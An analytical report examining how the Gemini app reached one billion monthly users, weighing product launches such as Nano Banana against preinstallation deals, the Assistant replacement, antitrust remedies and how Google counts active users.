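Google never said how much of the full 200 million increase came from Nano Banana. On the October earnings call, Pichai called it a "viral sensation" while praising Google's models, but he didn't say that it had caused the rise to 650 million, and he gave no cause when analysts asked questions afterwards, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). In the Business Insider interview, Woodward described "huge growth" among people aged 18 to 34 and said that the user base had become less heavily male. He also said that many people who came for the image editor went on to use Gemini for other things.

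Pichai also said that queries had tripled from the second quarter. Monthly users had grown by only 44 percent since July, so the average user was making about twice as many requests. That fits an image editor, since one picture can take several attempts. But the feature existed for only the last 36 days of the quarter. If queries had stayed at their second-quarter level until the launch, they would have had to run at about six times that level afterwards for the quarterly total to triple. Perhaps they did, or perhaps other uses were already growing. Pichai may also have been comparing the ends of the two quarters rather than their totals.

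Google also launched the Pixel 10 phones in August and was replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on Android. People had made 230 million Veo 3 videos by October, up from 70 million in July. From 6 August to 6 October, students in the United States, Japan, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil could claim a free year of a paid plan, according to Google's *Release notes*. The offer did not cover Thailand or the Philippines, so it can't explain the early enthusiasm there, but it may have added users elsewhere.

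The biggest unknown is how many of September's newcomers kept using the app. Woodward said many found other uses for it, but he gave no number. Someone who made one figurine on 13 September and never returned would have dropped out of a 30-day count by mid-October, two weeks before Pichai announced 650 million monthly users.

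## Launches from Gemini 3 to the billion-user announcement

The Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users in October 2025 to one billion in August 2026, while Google kept adding features. The evidence that any of these launches attracted new users is weaker than the evidence for Nano Banana, because Google appears not to have published another count of new users after a launch. Most of the usage figures it did release are counts of songs, images or tokens (the small pieces of text and other data that a model processes).

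| Launch | What it does | Who could use it in the app at first | Usage Google reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Answers harder questions | Everyone, with tighter limits for free users | Three times the daily tokens of 2.5 Pro |
| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | Answers faster and at lower cost | Everyone | None |
| Personal Intelligence, January 2026 | Draws on a person's other Google apps | Paying subscribers in the US | "Early traction has been good" |
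| Lyria 3, February 2026 | Makes short pieces of music | Adults, free or paying | Over 150 million songs by late April |
| Nano Banana 2, February 2026 | Makes and edits images | Everyone | One billion images in nearly half the time the first version took |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 19 May 2026 | Replaces the earlier Flash model | Everyone | None for the app |
| Omni, 19 May 2026 | Makes and edits video | Paying subscribers worldwide | 40 percent more daily users making videos |
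| Daily Brief, 19 May 2026 | Prepares a morning digest | Paying subscribers in the US | None |
| Spark, late May 2026 | Carries out tasks in the background | US subscribers to the most expensive plan | None |

### Gemini 3 and the slower winter

According to Reuters' *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Gemini 3 Pro briefly put Google ahead of its competitors in November 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI overtook it again with new models. Gemini 3 Flash became the app's default model in December, so people got it without choosing it or paying for it.

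In February 2026, Pichai told investors that engagement per user was "significantly higher", especially since the launch of Gemini 3, which he dated to December. He may have meant Gemini 3 Flash, since Gemini 3 Pro came out in November. He gave no figure for engagement. That winter the app gained about 31 million users a month, half the rate of the Nano Banana quarter.

The app's user growth slowed even if Google rounds each count down to the nearest 50 million. In that case, the app gained more than 150 million users between the July and October figures and fewer than 150 million between the October and February ones. Both periods lasted 98 days.

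Pichai could still be right, because engagement per user can change independently of the number of users. Suppose an app has ten users who each make ten requests a month. One person joins, and everyone starts making fifteen. Users have risen by 10 percent and requests by 65 percent, from 100 to 165. A better model can easily have this effect, because someone who gets a good answer to a hard question may return with another, but is already counted as a monthly user.

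Engagement per user can also rise because casual users leave. If five of ten people make twenty requests a month and the other five make one, the average is 10.5. If four of the casual users stop, the average rises to almost 17, though nobody is using the app more. Something like this may have happened after Nano Banana. A person who made one figurine in late October could have counted toward the 650 million, then dropped out of the monthly count by the end of November. The total could grow that winter only if newcomers outnumbered the people who left.

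Later figures support the idea that people were using Gemini more. In May 2026 Pichai said daily requests had grown more than sevenfold in a year. Monthly users had grown 2.25-fold, so requests per monthly user had roughly tripled. But that rise began before Gemini 3. If Pichai was comparing quarterly totals, the average user made about twice as many requests in the third quarter of 2025 as in the second.

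The token figure is weaker evidence of user growth. Gemini 3 Pro processed three times as many tokens a day as 2.5 Pro, but Google did not limit that comparison to the app. Token use can also rise without new users if a model writes longer answers or does more reasoning.

Gemini 3 probably gave existing users more reason to come back, but there is little sign that it brought in many new ones, since the app had been gaining 24 million to 30 million users a month even before Nano Banana. It also gave people less to post for their friends to copy, because a better answer is harder to show off than a picture of oneself as a figurine.

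### Personal data, songs and images

According to Google's Josh Woodward, Personal Intelligence connects the Gemini app to a person's other Google apps so that it can tailor its suggestions. For example, someone planning a trip could get suggestions that take account of a hotel booking in Gmail. The feature suits people who already store much of their personal information in Google's products, and the more of that information it can use, the less reason they have to switch to a rival. It was therefore more likely to help Google keep users than find new ones, at least while Google offered it only to subscribers.

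By late April 2026 Google had put Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app, AI Mode and the Chrome browser. That month it also connected the feature to Nano Banana 2, so the app could make images based on information it had about a person. Pichai called the early traction good but gave no user count.

Nano Banana 2 and Lyria 3 were more likely to attract new users because they were free and produced things worth sharing. They also came out soon after the February count of 750 million users, early enough to contribute to the 150 million the app gained by 19 May.

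Lyria probably contributed little to the app's growth. People made just over 150 million songs with it in roughly ten weeks. If each song had come from a different person, a fifth of the app's users would have tried it, but the actual share was probably lower because anyone who enjoys making a song is likely to make several. By August, people were making as many images with Gemini in a day as they had made songs in those ten weeks.

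Much of the improvement in Google's figure for Nano Banana 2 may reflect the app's growth. The app had a little over 450 million monthly users when the first version came out and more than 750 million when the second did. If each user had made images at the same rate as before, the larger audience would have reached one billion images in about 60 percent of the time. Many users also already knew what the tool could do, whereas Google had to introduce it in August 2025.

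Google did not credit either tool with the growth in users that spring. It also made less visible improvements to the app. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a new audio model, made spoken conversations more natural, and an upgrade to 3.1 Pro improved the Deep Research tool. Any of these could have helped a little, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

### The May launches and Spark

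Google announced its next group of launches at I/O on 19 May 2026, the same day it announced 900 million monthly users. These launches could therefore have contributed only to the growth from 900 million to one billion.

Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most widely available, and everyone could use it from that day. Pichai said it beat the older 3.1 Pro on almost all benchmarks and produced text four times as fast as other leading models. It gave free users a better model than before, but *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* (2026) reported that five days later it ranked only ninth for text and tenth for web development in Arena's blind votes.

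Google also redesigned the app for everyone. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) describes answers that mix text with images, timelines and narrated video. Google built Gemini Live into the main app so people could switch between typing and talking, and changed the microphone so it would not cut them off when they paused to think.

Omni makes videos from any mix of text, pictures and existing footage. A person can upload a clip and ask for a different background or a slow zoom, or create an avatar that looks and sounds like them. In July Pichai said that the number of people making videos in the app each day had risen 40 percent since the launch. He did not give the starting number, so it is unclear how many more people that was. Some of them had surely used Gemini before.

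With permission, Daily Brief reads a person's Gmail, calendar and tasks and picks out what needs attention that day. It also suggests next steps, and the user can influence later digests by marking each one good or bad.

Spark acts for the user. It runs on Google's computers, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is closed. A user can tell it to check every credit card statement for new or hidden subscription fees, and it will repeat the check each month without another request. It can also gather notes from emails and chats into a document and draft the email that goes with it. The user chooses which apps it connects to, and Google designed it to ask before it spends money or sends an email. In July Google let it use a person's logged-in accounts and saved passwords, with permission, for errands such as arranging apartment viewings, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced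 in July 2026* (2026).

Google first gave Spark only to selected testers and planned to release a test version to US subscribers to Google AI Ultra a week later. That subscription cost $100 a month by August, according to SiliconANGLE. Google had extended Spark to other countries by 22 July, less than three weeks before the billion-user announcement.

Google has not published a subscriber count for Ultra, but even by a generous estimate, Spark added few users to the total. If five million people had subscribed by August, they would be paying $6 billion a year. If half of them were new to Gemini, Spark would have added 2.5 million users, or 2.5 percent of the last 100 million. The real share was probably much lower, since few people would spend $100 a month on an app they had never tried.

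Spark may have helped indirectly, if news about it led people to try the free app. Spark and Daily Brief are more likely to affect daily use than monthly use. A subscriber who used to open Gemini every Sunday and now reads a digest every morning adds to the daily count on six more days a week, but was already in the monthly count. Pichai said in July that users loved both features and that daily active users had tripled in a year, but the features had been available for only the last two months of that year, and only to subscribers.

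### The missing Gemini 3.5 Pro

At I/O, Pichai also promised a new top model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. He said Google was already using it internally and would release it "next month". Google did not release the model in June, and still had not when it announced one billion users.

Coding was a large part of the problem. Google had changed the model's training data to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*. In May, Pichai had admitted that Google was "a bit behind" in agentic coding, in which a model works through a long programming task largely on its own. Google told Bloomberg that it was testing 3.5 Pro with partners. On 22 July, Pichai said the model was still in testing and that Google had begun training its successor, Gemini 4.

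On 5 August Alphabet reorganized its AI division. Hassabis gave up his main managerial role to become Alphabet's chief scientist, several leaders of the Gemini models left the company, and Alphabet's shares fell 4 percent, as Cai reported in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge of both the Gemini models and app, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

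The announcement of one billion users came six days later, at an awkward time for Google. The day before, Fortune (2026) had reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and that three DeepMind engineers blamed the company for not prioritizing coding. On the day of the announcement, IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) relayed a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Google might have shelved the model. At the time, Google ranked eighth among AI laboratories on an index of model performance from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

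Google never released 3.5 Pro. It had discarded several versions because they improved too little on Flash, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) says Google canceled 3.5 Pro and moved on to Gemini 4 Argon, which it unveiled at the end of September. Argon reached the Gemini app on 13 October, nine weeks after the billion-user announcement, but only for subscribers to the Pro and Ultra plans, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026).

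User growth slowed somewhat during the delay, from about 44 million a month between February and I/O to about 36 million a month between I/O and the announcement. Rounding in Google's figures could explain the difference, but the delay may also have reduced growth. By the published figures, the app still grew slightly faster without the best model than it had in the winter, when Google briefly had a leading one.

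Part of the reason may be that most people had little use for the coding improvements expected from 3.5 Pro. Coding matters much more to software companies than to someone who wants help with homework or a picture of a dog. Free users also got better models during the delay, as Google released 3.5 Flash in May and 3.6 Flash on 21 July. If Google had limited 3.5 Pro to subscribers, as it later did with Argon, most users would never have tried it.

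Outside observers pointed to Google's reach to explain the app's growth. Fortune (2026) wrote in May that the 900 million figure showed how Google could use its existing products to spread new AI features around the world. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users* called Google's audience its main asset in the face of its "technological lag". The app kept growing through a bad summer for Google's models, which fits that explanation well but doesn't show how many users came from any particular phone or product.

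### The announcement on 11 August

Pichai announced the milestone on X, writing that people were using the app "to spark new ideas and get things done". *Google Gemini App Surpasses 1 Billion Monthly Active Users* (iPhone in Canada, 2026) reproduces the post. Pichai also congratulated Woodward and the Gemini team, and called Gemini Google's fastest-growing product and its fourteenth to reach a billion users, which is consistent with the thirteen he had counted in his speech at I/O.

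*Gemini app hits 1 billion monthly users, Google teases what's next* (Li, 2026) reports that Woodward wrote separately about what Google had learned "from the first billion, and what's coming next". The app would soon get voices in more than 60 regional dialects, and new study tools over the following weeks. Google would announce more automation for Android at its Pixel event the next day.

Google's blog post consisted mostly of usage figures. It said that 63 percent of users talk to Gemini, which would be at least 630 million people, and that more of them now use only their voice. It also said that "busy parents" are 43 percent more likely to use voice for everyday tasks. One in five Gemini Live interactions also involves the camera or a shared screen, which Google said was popular with students and people doing home repairs. Thirty-eight percent of school-related requests include an attachment.

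Search Engine Journal (2026) noted that Google did not explain how it measured these figures or over what period. The count of voice users may include people who spoke to Gemini once to set a timer as well as people who never type. Google also gave no earlier percentage for comparison, and people who talk to Gemini may type to it as well, so the figures do not establish the "clear pivot away from traditional typed text prompts" that iPhone in Canada saw in them.

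The 63 percent is a share of people, the one in five is a share of Live interactions, and the 38 percent is a share of school requests. The Live figure therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the app's users, or 200 million people, use the camera. A user who asks Gemini to check a photographed worksheet counts toward the 38 percent but may not use voice or Live.

Gemini was generating more than 150 million images a day, or between four and five a month for each user. Google gave this number as Gemini's total and mentioned small businesses only as keen users, though iPhone in Canada attributes all of the images to small businesses and creators. At I/O, Pichai had said that people had made more than 50 billion images with the Nano Banana models, an average of about 188 million a day since August 2025. Google's figures don't show whether the later number is lower because image-making had slowed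 by August 2026 or because many of the 50 billion came from other products that use the same models.

The post also said Gemini can act in more than 40 popular Android apps, such as by booking a ride or reserving a table. Few people could use this feature. Search Engine Journal found that Google offered it only as a test version, to adults in the United States and South Korea with certain Pixel and Samsung phones. Some tasks, including booking travel and buying tickets, worked only on Samsung's two newest folding phones. Google had expanded the feature from a few apps to more than 40 on 22 July, so the expansion had almost no time to affect the user count.

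Google reported more than 100 million active users on iPhones and iPads, and said the heaviest users of the Mac app send requests about twice as often as people do elsewhere. It did not say how many of the billion users pay. SiliconANGLE considered that omission more important than usual because Alphabet expected to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on infrastructure that runs models such as Gemini.

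## Preinstallation, default placement and free offers

Someone can become a monthly user of the Gemini app without looking for it. Suppose a woman buys an Android phone that comes with Gemini. She holds down the side button, which opened Google Assistant on her old phone, and Gemini opens instead. She asks whether it will rain and doesn't use the app again for weeks. Google has not defined an active user, but that one question may be enough to count her for the month.

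Someone who has the app on their phone but never uses it isn't counted as a user. AppGoblin, an app-tracking website, estimated in its *Google Gemini* listing that the Android app had about 2.1 billion installs around July 2026. Google reported 950 million monthly users that month across all devices and the web. If the estimate is right, more than half of those installs had no monthly user, though some were surely on phones that people had since replaced. The listing also showed 146 million new installs in four weeks, roughly four times the rate at which Gemini was gaining users.

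Google has several ways of putting Gemini in front of people, and some leave them with more to do than others:

| Route | What Google or a partner does | What the person still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preinstallation | Sells the phone with the app on it | Find the app and open it |
| Default placement | Makes the assistant button or wake phrase open Gemini | Press the button or speak |
| Links from other Google products | Adds a Gemini button to another app | Tap the button |
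| Free or bundled subscription | Gives away a paid plan | Claim the plan and use the app |

A preinstalled app is not always the default one. Motorola agreed to preload the rival AI app Perplexity on new phones, but not on the home screen and without a wake phrase, according to the remedies ruling in the search antitrust case, *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025). Owners can also change a default. Samsung's *How to use Gemini on your Galaxy phone or tablet* explains how to choose a different assistant and how to change what a long press of the side button opens, but both settings are several menus deep.

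### Samsung and other phone makers

In March 2024, a month after the Android app came out, Google drafted a deal with Samsung that combined preinstallation with a free trial of Google's $20-a-month AI plan for buyers of Galaxy S22, S23 and S24 phones. Samsung would advertise the trial, put the Gemini app on the home screen and earn a payment for each customer who kept subscribing, according to terms circulated by Castleberry (2024), a partnerships director at Google.

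Google cared a lot about the home screen. Two weeks later, Castleberry told colleagues in an internal email that a free trial without preloaded apps would be "of minimal value". Trials offered through phone makers and telecom companies had underperformed when the phones did not have Google's products built in. Castleberry argued that preloading Gemini would get more people to use it, and that some of them would then pay. Because the email was internal, it is better evidence of what Google believed than a sales pitch to Samsung would be.

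Samsung turned the offer down and asked for a broader deal. The companies signed a Gemini agreement on 16 November 2024, according to the exhibit list in the Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2025). Peter Fitzgerald, Google's vice president for platforms and device partnerships, testified in April 2025 that Google had started paying Samsung that January. heise online's *For Gemini as a standard app* reported that the payments were for making Gemini the standard AI app on the Galaxy S25 and other Samsung models.

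The size of the payments is not public. BGR attributed the phrase "enormous sum" to David Dahlquist, a Justice Department lawyer who was arguing that Google was repeating "the monopolist playbook", while NDTV reported that Google itself had admitted to paying such a sum. Reports also differ on what Samsung received besides the fixed monthly payment. NDTV mentioned a share of Gemini subscription revenue, while Dahlquist listed activation bonuses and advertising revenue. Samsung may have received all of these.

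According to Waweru (2025), internal documents suggested that Google had considered even more restrictive deals. But days before the hearing began, Google signed a new revenue-sharing agreement with Samsung, PPC Land reported. In it, Google stated that Samsung remained free to preload ChatGPT, Copilot or Perplexity, or to make one of them the default.

Google also had deals with Motorola and Lenovo that covered Gemini. One contract, apparently with one of those two, required the phone maker to put the Gemini app on the home screen of certain phones. If a mobile carrier objected, the app could go in a folder of Google apps on the home screen instead.

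The Galaxy S25 probably accounts for only a small part of Gemini's growth in the winter of 2024–25. Google's payments began in January, about halfway through the period in which the app went from 90 million to 350 million monthly users. Even if 30 million people had bought an S25 by the end of March and all of them were new to Gemini, they would make up less than an eighth of the increase. The agreement also covered other Samsung models, so its total effect may have been larger.

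### The end of Google Assistant

Replacing Google Assistant with Gemini could add far more users than putting Gemini on one new phone, because hundreds of Android models already had Assistant. It could also add users who don't change their habits. Someone who uses Assistant only to set a timer once a month, by saying "Hey Google", may be counted as a monthly Gemini user if Gemini starts answering instead.

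In notes for an Alphabet board update in October 2024, Google described upgrading Assistant users to Gemini as an additional source of monthly Gemini users in the fourth quarter. The number it expected to gain is redacted in the public copy. Google's estimate excluded people who relied on Assistant for things Gemini could not yet do well, such as playing music on Spotify. It also excluded users in Indonesia and the Philippines, where Google was already moving people to Gemini.

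In the notes, a monthly user of Assistant is anyone with "L28>0", which apparently means at least one day of use in the last 28. Google may count Gemini users differently.

Google planned to finish replacing Assistant in 2025 but extended the process into 2026, according to Li (2026), in *Google Assistant shutting down on Android and Wear OS in September*. In early August 2026, Google emailed users to say that it would start removing Assistant on 4 September and that this might take a few weeks. After that, they could not switch back.

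The September shutdown covered Android phones and tablets, watches that run Google's Wear OS, headphones, and cars that show Android Auto from a phone. Cars with Google's software built in would keep Assistant. Google said Gemini was also coming to its televisions, speakers and smart displays, but the September date did not apply to them.

Gemini reached one billion monthly users more than three weeks before Google began removing Assistant, so the removal did not produce the milestone. Until the removal began, people whom Google had moved to Gemini could return to Assistant through a setting in the app. Many probably never looked for the setting, but those who strongly disliked Gemini could use it.

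There is no sign of a surge after the shutdown either. Google was still reporting "1B+" monthly users on 28 October, though that figure is too vague to rule out a surge. Most people who used Assistant on their phones may already have tried Gemini by September.

### Free plans, new countries and links

Free subscriptions are a less direct way to gain monthly users, because the basic Gemini app is already free. A student who claims a free year of a paid plan may already be a monthly user. The offer raises the monthly count only if it attracts someone new or keeps someone who would have left.

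Google's offer to students in five countries ran from August to October 2025, during the Nano Banana craze, so the published totals don't show how much growth came from each. Some students would have started using Gemini without the offer. A year earlier, in the October 2024 board notes, Google credited the return to school with part of that autumn's growth in daily users.

Mobile operators can also include a paid plan with a phone contract, as Reliance Jio has done in India. Such a bundle could reach a very large number of people, but only customers who open Gemini count as monthly users. Castleberry's 2024 complaint about telecom trials is a reason to doubt that bundles alone increase use much. By autumn 2025, however, Indian customers had a popular image editor to try.

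In July 2024, Google also announced the mobile app in more countries, wider access for teenagers, and a way to chat with Gemini inside Google Messages in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (Google, 2024). The website was already available almost everywhere, so for many people the mobile app just made Gemini more convenient to use.

The expansion came shortly before a period of fast growth. According to the board notes, daily users had doubled in less than four months by October 2024, and a large share of the third quarter's growth came from Indonesia, India and the Philippines. The notes do not separate the effect of new availability from that of the Assistant upgrade, which was already under way in two of those countries.

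The effect of links from other Google products is harder to assess. Waweru credited Gemini's early growth partly to Google's Workspace office apps and the Chrome browser. But the official count covers only people who open the Gemini app or website, according to The Next Web's *Gemini has a billion monthly users*. If that is right, summarizing an email with Gemini inside Gmail doesn't count as use, but following a link from Gmail to the Gemini website does. Google began bringing Gemini to Chrome on Android in August 2026, too late to have contributed much to the first billion users.

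### What the court allowed

The agreements with phone makers became part of the search case because Google had kept its search monopoly by paying for exclusive default placement of its search engine, which Judge Amit Mehta ruled illegal in August 2024. When he decided on remedies on 2 September 2025, he also wanted to stop Google from using its power in search to win the market for chatbots.

Mehta barred exclusive contracts for distributing the Gemini app. Google could no longer require phone makers to carry Gemini in order to get the Play Store or another Google app, or forbid them to carry a rival's chatbot. It also could not make payments for placing one app, such as Search, conditional on placing another, such as Gemini.

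Google could still pay for placement if the payments did not depend on exclusivity and the contract lasted no more than a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Mehta accepted that banning the payments might open the market to competitors, but feared that it would hurt phone makers, carriers and small browser companies that relied on the money. He also thought AI companies now had enough funding to bid against Google. He left open the possibility of a ban later if competition did not recover.

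Google and the Justice Department then disagreed over what the ruling meant. Google proposed wording that would have let it require phone makers to distribute Gemini if they wanted Google Maps. It argued that Gemini had no market power and that competitors should not have more freedom than Google. Mehta rejected the wording on 5 December 2025, calling it a "semantic head fake" in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

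The final judgment, issued the same day, also covers unwritten conditions, so Google may not deny a company the Play Store for refusing to install Gemini. Google had wanted longer contracts that partners could leave each year, but Mehta required every agreement to end after one year so that rivals would have a regular chance to bid. The two-year Samsung deal that Fitzgerald described would exceed that limit.

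Mehta also rejected the Justice Department's proposal for a general clause against "any exclusive contract" involving these products. He found it too vague to enforce and kept the specific bans.

The judgment lasts six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). Under the September ruling, most of the judgment's terms were to take effect 60 days after it was issued, which would be early February 2026. According to Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*, a separate appeal over the remedies began while the 2024 ruling against Google was still under appeal.

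The judgment probably had little effect on Gemini's growth before August 2026. The app gained users faster between February and May than over the winter. The ban on tying Gemini to the Play Store applies only to devices sold in the United States, according to the passage quoted in Mealey's *Judge Issues Judgment Outlining Injunctions In Antitrust Suits Against Google* (2025). Google could keep paying for placement in the United States, and the judgment did not stop it from replacing its own assistant with Gemini.

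### Distribution or a better product?

Several reports on the billion-user announcement attributed much of the growth to distribution. SiliconANGLE wrote that a "meaningful share" of users had arrived through a default rather than a deliberate download. Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app* said installation on Android devices had driven most of the adoption, but gave no evidence.

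The best evidence for this view comes from the winter of 2024–25. Google had planned to move Assistant users to Gemini in the fourth quarter. It signed the Samsung agreement in November and began paying in January. That winter, Gemini gained far more monthly users than its launches or downloads could explain.

People also weren't using Gemini much at the time. Google estimated that in late March 2025 the app handled about 140 million queries a day and ChatGPT about 1.2 billion, according to Mehta's September ruling. Gemini had 350 million monthly users and ChatGPT had 600 million by Google's estimate, so the average user made about 12 queries over 30 days on Gemini and about 60 on ChatGPT. People who discover an app by pressing a button might well use it this lightly, but so might people who chose to try it and preferred ChatGPT.

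Growth then fell by about half in spring 2025, although Samsung was still selling phones with Gemini. The slowdown weakens the distribution argument if new phones were the main source of users, but less so if most users came from Assistant, because Google can move each Assistant user to Gemini only once. Without the hidden numbers in the board notes, it is impossible to tell how many users came from Assistant.

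The argument that the product itself drove Gemini's growth rests partly on iPhones. Google reported more than 100 million active users on Apple's mobile devices in August 2026. The Next Web called this the strongest number in the announcement because Google "owns no distribution at all" there. This slightly exaggerates, since Google can advertise Gemini in its own iPhone apps and in 2024 put it inside one of them. But iPhones do not come with Gemini, so people had to choose to install it.

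The iPhone figure is more useful as a measure of growth. Based on Moore and Zhao's estimate, the app had at most about 50 million iPhone users in July 2025. The number of iPhone users therefore at least doubled in about a year, while Gemini's total grew from 450 million to one billion. Gemini seems to have grown about as fast on iPhones as it did overall, and Android defaults can't explain the iPhone growth. The comparison is rough because it combines an outside estimate with Google's figure, and Google did not say whether its 100 million were monthly users.

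Android phones outnumber iPhones worldwide by well over two to one, but Moore and Zhao estimate that the ratio among Gemini's mobile users in 2025 was almost nine to one. Preinstallation probably accounts for some of that gap, but Android is also especially common in India and Southeast Asia, where Gemini was popular.

The iPhone figure doesn't show how many people use Gemini's Android app, because Google also counts people who use the website. Reports often infer too much from it. Gizmodo wrote that it implied "most of the rest are probably Android users", which may be true but doesn't follow. Suppose 100 million people use Gemini on iPhones. The total would be one billion if 500 million others used the Android app and 400 million used only the website on a computer, but also if 800 million used the Android app and 100 million used only the website.

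9to5Google said more cautiously that over a tenth of users were on iOS. AppGoblin estimates that Gemini has 257 million monthly users on Android. Together with the iPhone users, that would leave almost 600 million of July's 950 million users on the web alone, which seems far too many. The Android estimate is probably much too low, but there is no official number.

The surge after Nano Banana's release in August 2025 is the clearest case of the product attracting users. People whose phones already had Gemini did not need to download it, so the jump in downloads that September came mostly from people who sought out the app. Google was replacing Assistant with Gemini both before and after the release, so the replacement is unlikely to have caused such a sudden jump.

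Distribution may have helped even during the Nano Banana trend. Indonesia and the Philippines, where Google first moved Assistant users to Gemini, were among the countries that made the most Nano Banana images in early September 2025. An early Assistant upgrade was not essential, since the figurine trend started in Thailand. But some people in Indonesia and the Philippines may already have had the Gemini app when they saw their friends' figurines.

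## What the one billion figure counts

Google has not published a definition of a Gemini user. When it announced the figure in August 2026, it did not say what a person has to do to be counted, as SiliconANGLE pointed out the same day.

The figure most likely covers people who use Gemini on a phone, on a computer or at gemini.google.com, and leaves out those who use Google's AI only in Search or Gmail. It is less clear whether it includes people who reach Gemini through the assistant button on Android phones, as many do.

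### App, website or ecosystem

Press accounts differ on what the figure counts. The Next Web wrote that it covers people who open the Gemini app or website "and nothing else", but did not say how it knew. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Google counted people who use the Gemini app "across its ecosystem". That could mean the app on every kind of device, in which case the two accounts agree, or it could mean Gemini inside Google's other products, which would be a much broader count.

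The narrower reading was already common before the milestone. When Google reported 650 million users in late 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that this "presumably" meant users of the Android and iPhone apps plus direct visitors to the website. He based this on the wording of a Google blog post, and people outside the company have had little evidence beyond that.

Google's own numbers rule out the broadest reading. In July 2026, Pichai reported 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app and more than one billion for AI Mode. If everyone who used AI Mode counted as a Gemini app user, the app's figure would be at least as high as AI Mode's. The same goes for AI Overviews, which had more than 2.5 billion users in May.

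This arithmetic doesn't work for Gmail or Google Docs, because Google has not said how many people use Gemini in them. Schoon wrote in April 2025 that it was unclear whether the court figures included such use. They probably didn't, since Google calls the product "the Gemini app" and usually reports on its other products separately, but Google has not confirmed that.

Android is the most important uncertain case. BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT’s user growth has slowed* cites a December 2025 Sensor Tower estimate that about twice as many Android users in the United States used Gemini directly through the phone's operating system as through the standalone app. Use through the operating system includes opening Gemini with the assistant button.

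Google probably counts these people, because it expected the move from Google Assistant to add to Gemini's monthly users. People who used Assistant mostly opened it by pressing a button or saying "Hey Google", so the move would have added few users if Google counted only those who tapped the icon.

### Hard cases

It is clear whether some uses of Gemini count toward the one billion figure, but for others it depends on rules that Google has not made public.

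| What happens during the month | Does it add a monthly user? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone asks the app one question and never returns | Almost certainly | One use is the normal threshold for a monthly active user |
| Someone uses gemini.google.com in Chrome | Almost certainly | Press accounts agree that the website counts |
| Someone asks a question with the assistant button | Probably | Google expected former Assistant users to raise the total |
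| Someone presses the assistant button by mistake | Unknown | Google has not said whether opening Gemini is enough |
| One person uses Gemini with two Google accounts | Unknown, but possibly two | Google has not said whether it counts accounts or people |
| Someone uses only the Gemini panel in Chrome | Unknown | Google has not said |
| Someone summarizes an email with Gemini in Gmail | Probably not | Gmail is a separate product |
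| Someone talks to Gemini only on a smart speaker | Unknown | Google has not said |
| Someone uses only AI Mode | No | AI Mode had more users than the app |

The assistant button now opens Gemini on many phones, so some people will open it by mistake. Google could count only people who send a request, which would exclude most accidental users, or it could count everyone who opens Gemini.

Apple, by contrast, publishes its rule for the usage figures it gives to app developers. Its *App Store Connect Analytics Help* defines a session as a use of at least two seconds, and an active device as one with at least one session in the period. Under that rule, a device would count as active even if someone opened the app on it by mistake and closed it after three seconds. Google doesn't have to use the same rule for its total.

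Even rare accidental presses could affect the count because so many phones have the app. AppGoblin estimates that it has 2.1 billion Android installs. If one in twenty of those had a mistaken press in a given month and no other use, that would be about 105 million installs. The true share could be far smaller, and Google may filter such presses out, so this is not an estimate of accidental users.

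A more ordinary problem is that one person may have two accounts. Google's headline refers to "people", but companies mostly record accounts and devices. A woman who plans meals with Gemini on her personal account and writes reports with it on her work account may be counted as two users. If one person in twenty had a second active account, a billion active accounts would belong to about 952 million people, which is still close to the announced figure.

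Smart speakers could instead make the count lower than the number of people using Gemini. Suppose a family of four asks Gemini questions through a kitchen speaker that uses the father's account. If Google includes speakers and counts accounts, the family adds one user. If the father also has the app on his phone, the speaker adds nobody.

### How many people use it every day

The only public daily user figures for Gemini come from the slide from the 2025 antitrust hearing. Schoon reported that the slide listed 9 million daily users in October 2024, when the app had 90 million monthly users, and 35 million in March 2025, when it had 350 million. In both months, daily users were 10 percent of monthly users.

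Multiplying that ratio by the 30 days of a month shows that the average monthly user opened the app on three days. The average is a poor guide to how often any one person used it. In a group of 100 monthly users, everyone might have used Gemini on three days. The ratio would be almost the same if seven had used it every day and the other 93 on only one day.

The ratio stayed the same while the app almost quadrupled in size. Gemini gained 260 million monthly users and 26 million daily users that winter, so the larger audience used the app about as regularly as the smaller one had. If Google's move away from Assistant brought in millions of people who pressed a button once a month, others must have used Gemini often enough to make up for them. But the figures are too rounded to show a small change. The nine million daily users in October could have been between 8.5 and 9.5 million, which would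 put that month's ratio between 9.4 and 10.6 percent.

Google has since said how fast daily users grew but not how many there are. Pichai said in July 2026 that daily users had tripled in the last year. Monthly users rose from 450 million to 950 million over the same year, or about 2.1-fold, so the ratio of daily to monthly users rose about 1.4-fold. If Google rounded both monthly figures down to the nearest 50 million, the increase in the ratio was between 1.35-fold and 1.6-fold.

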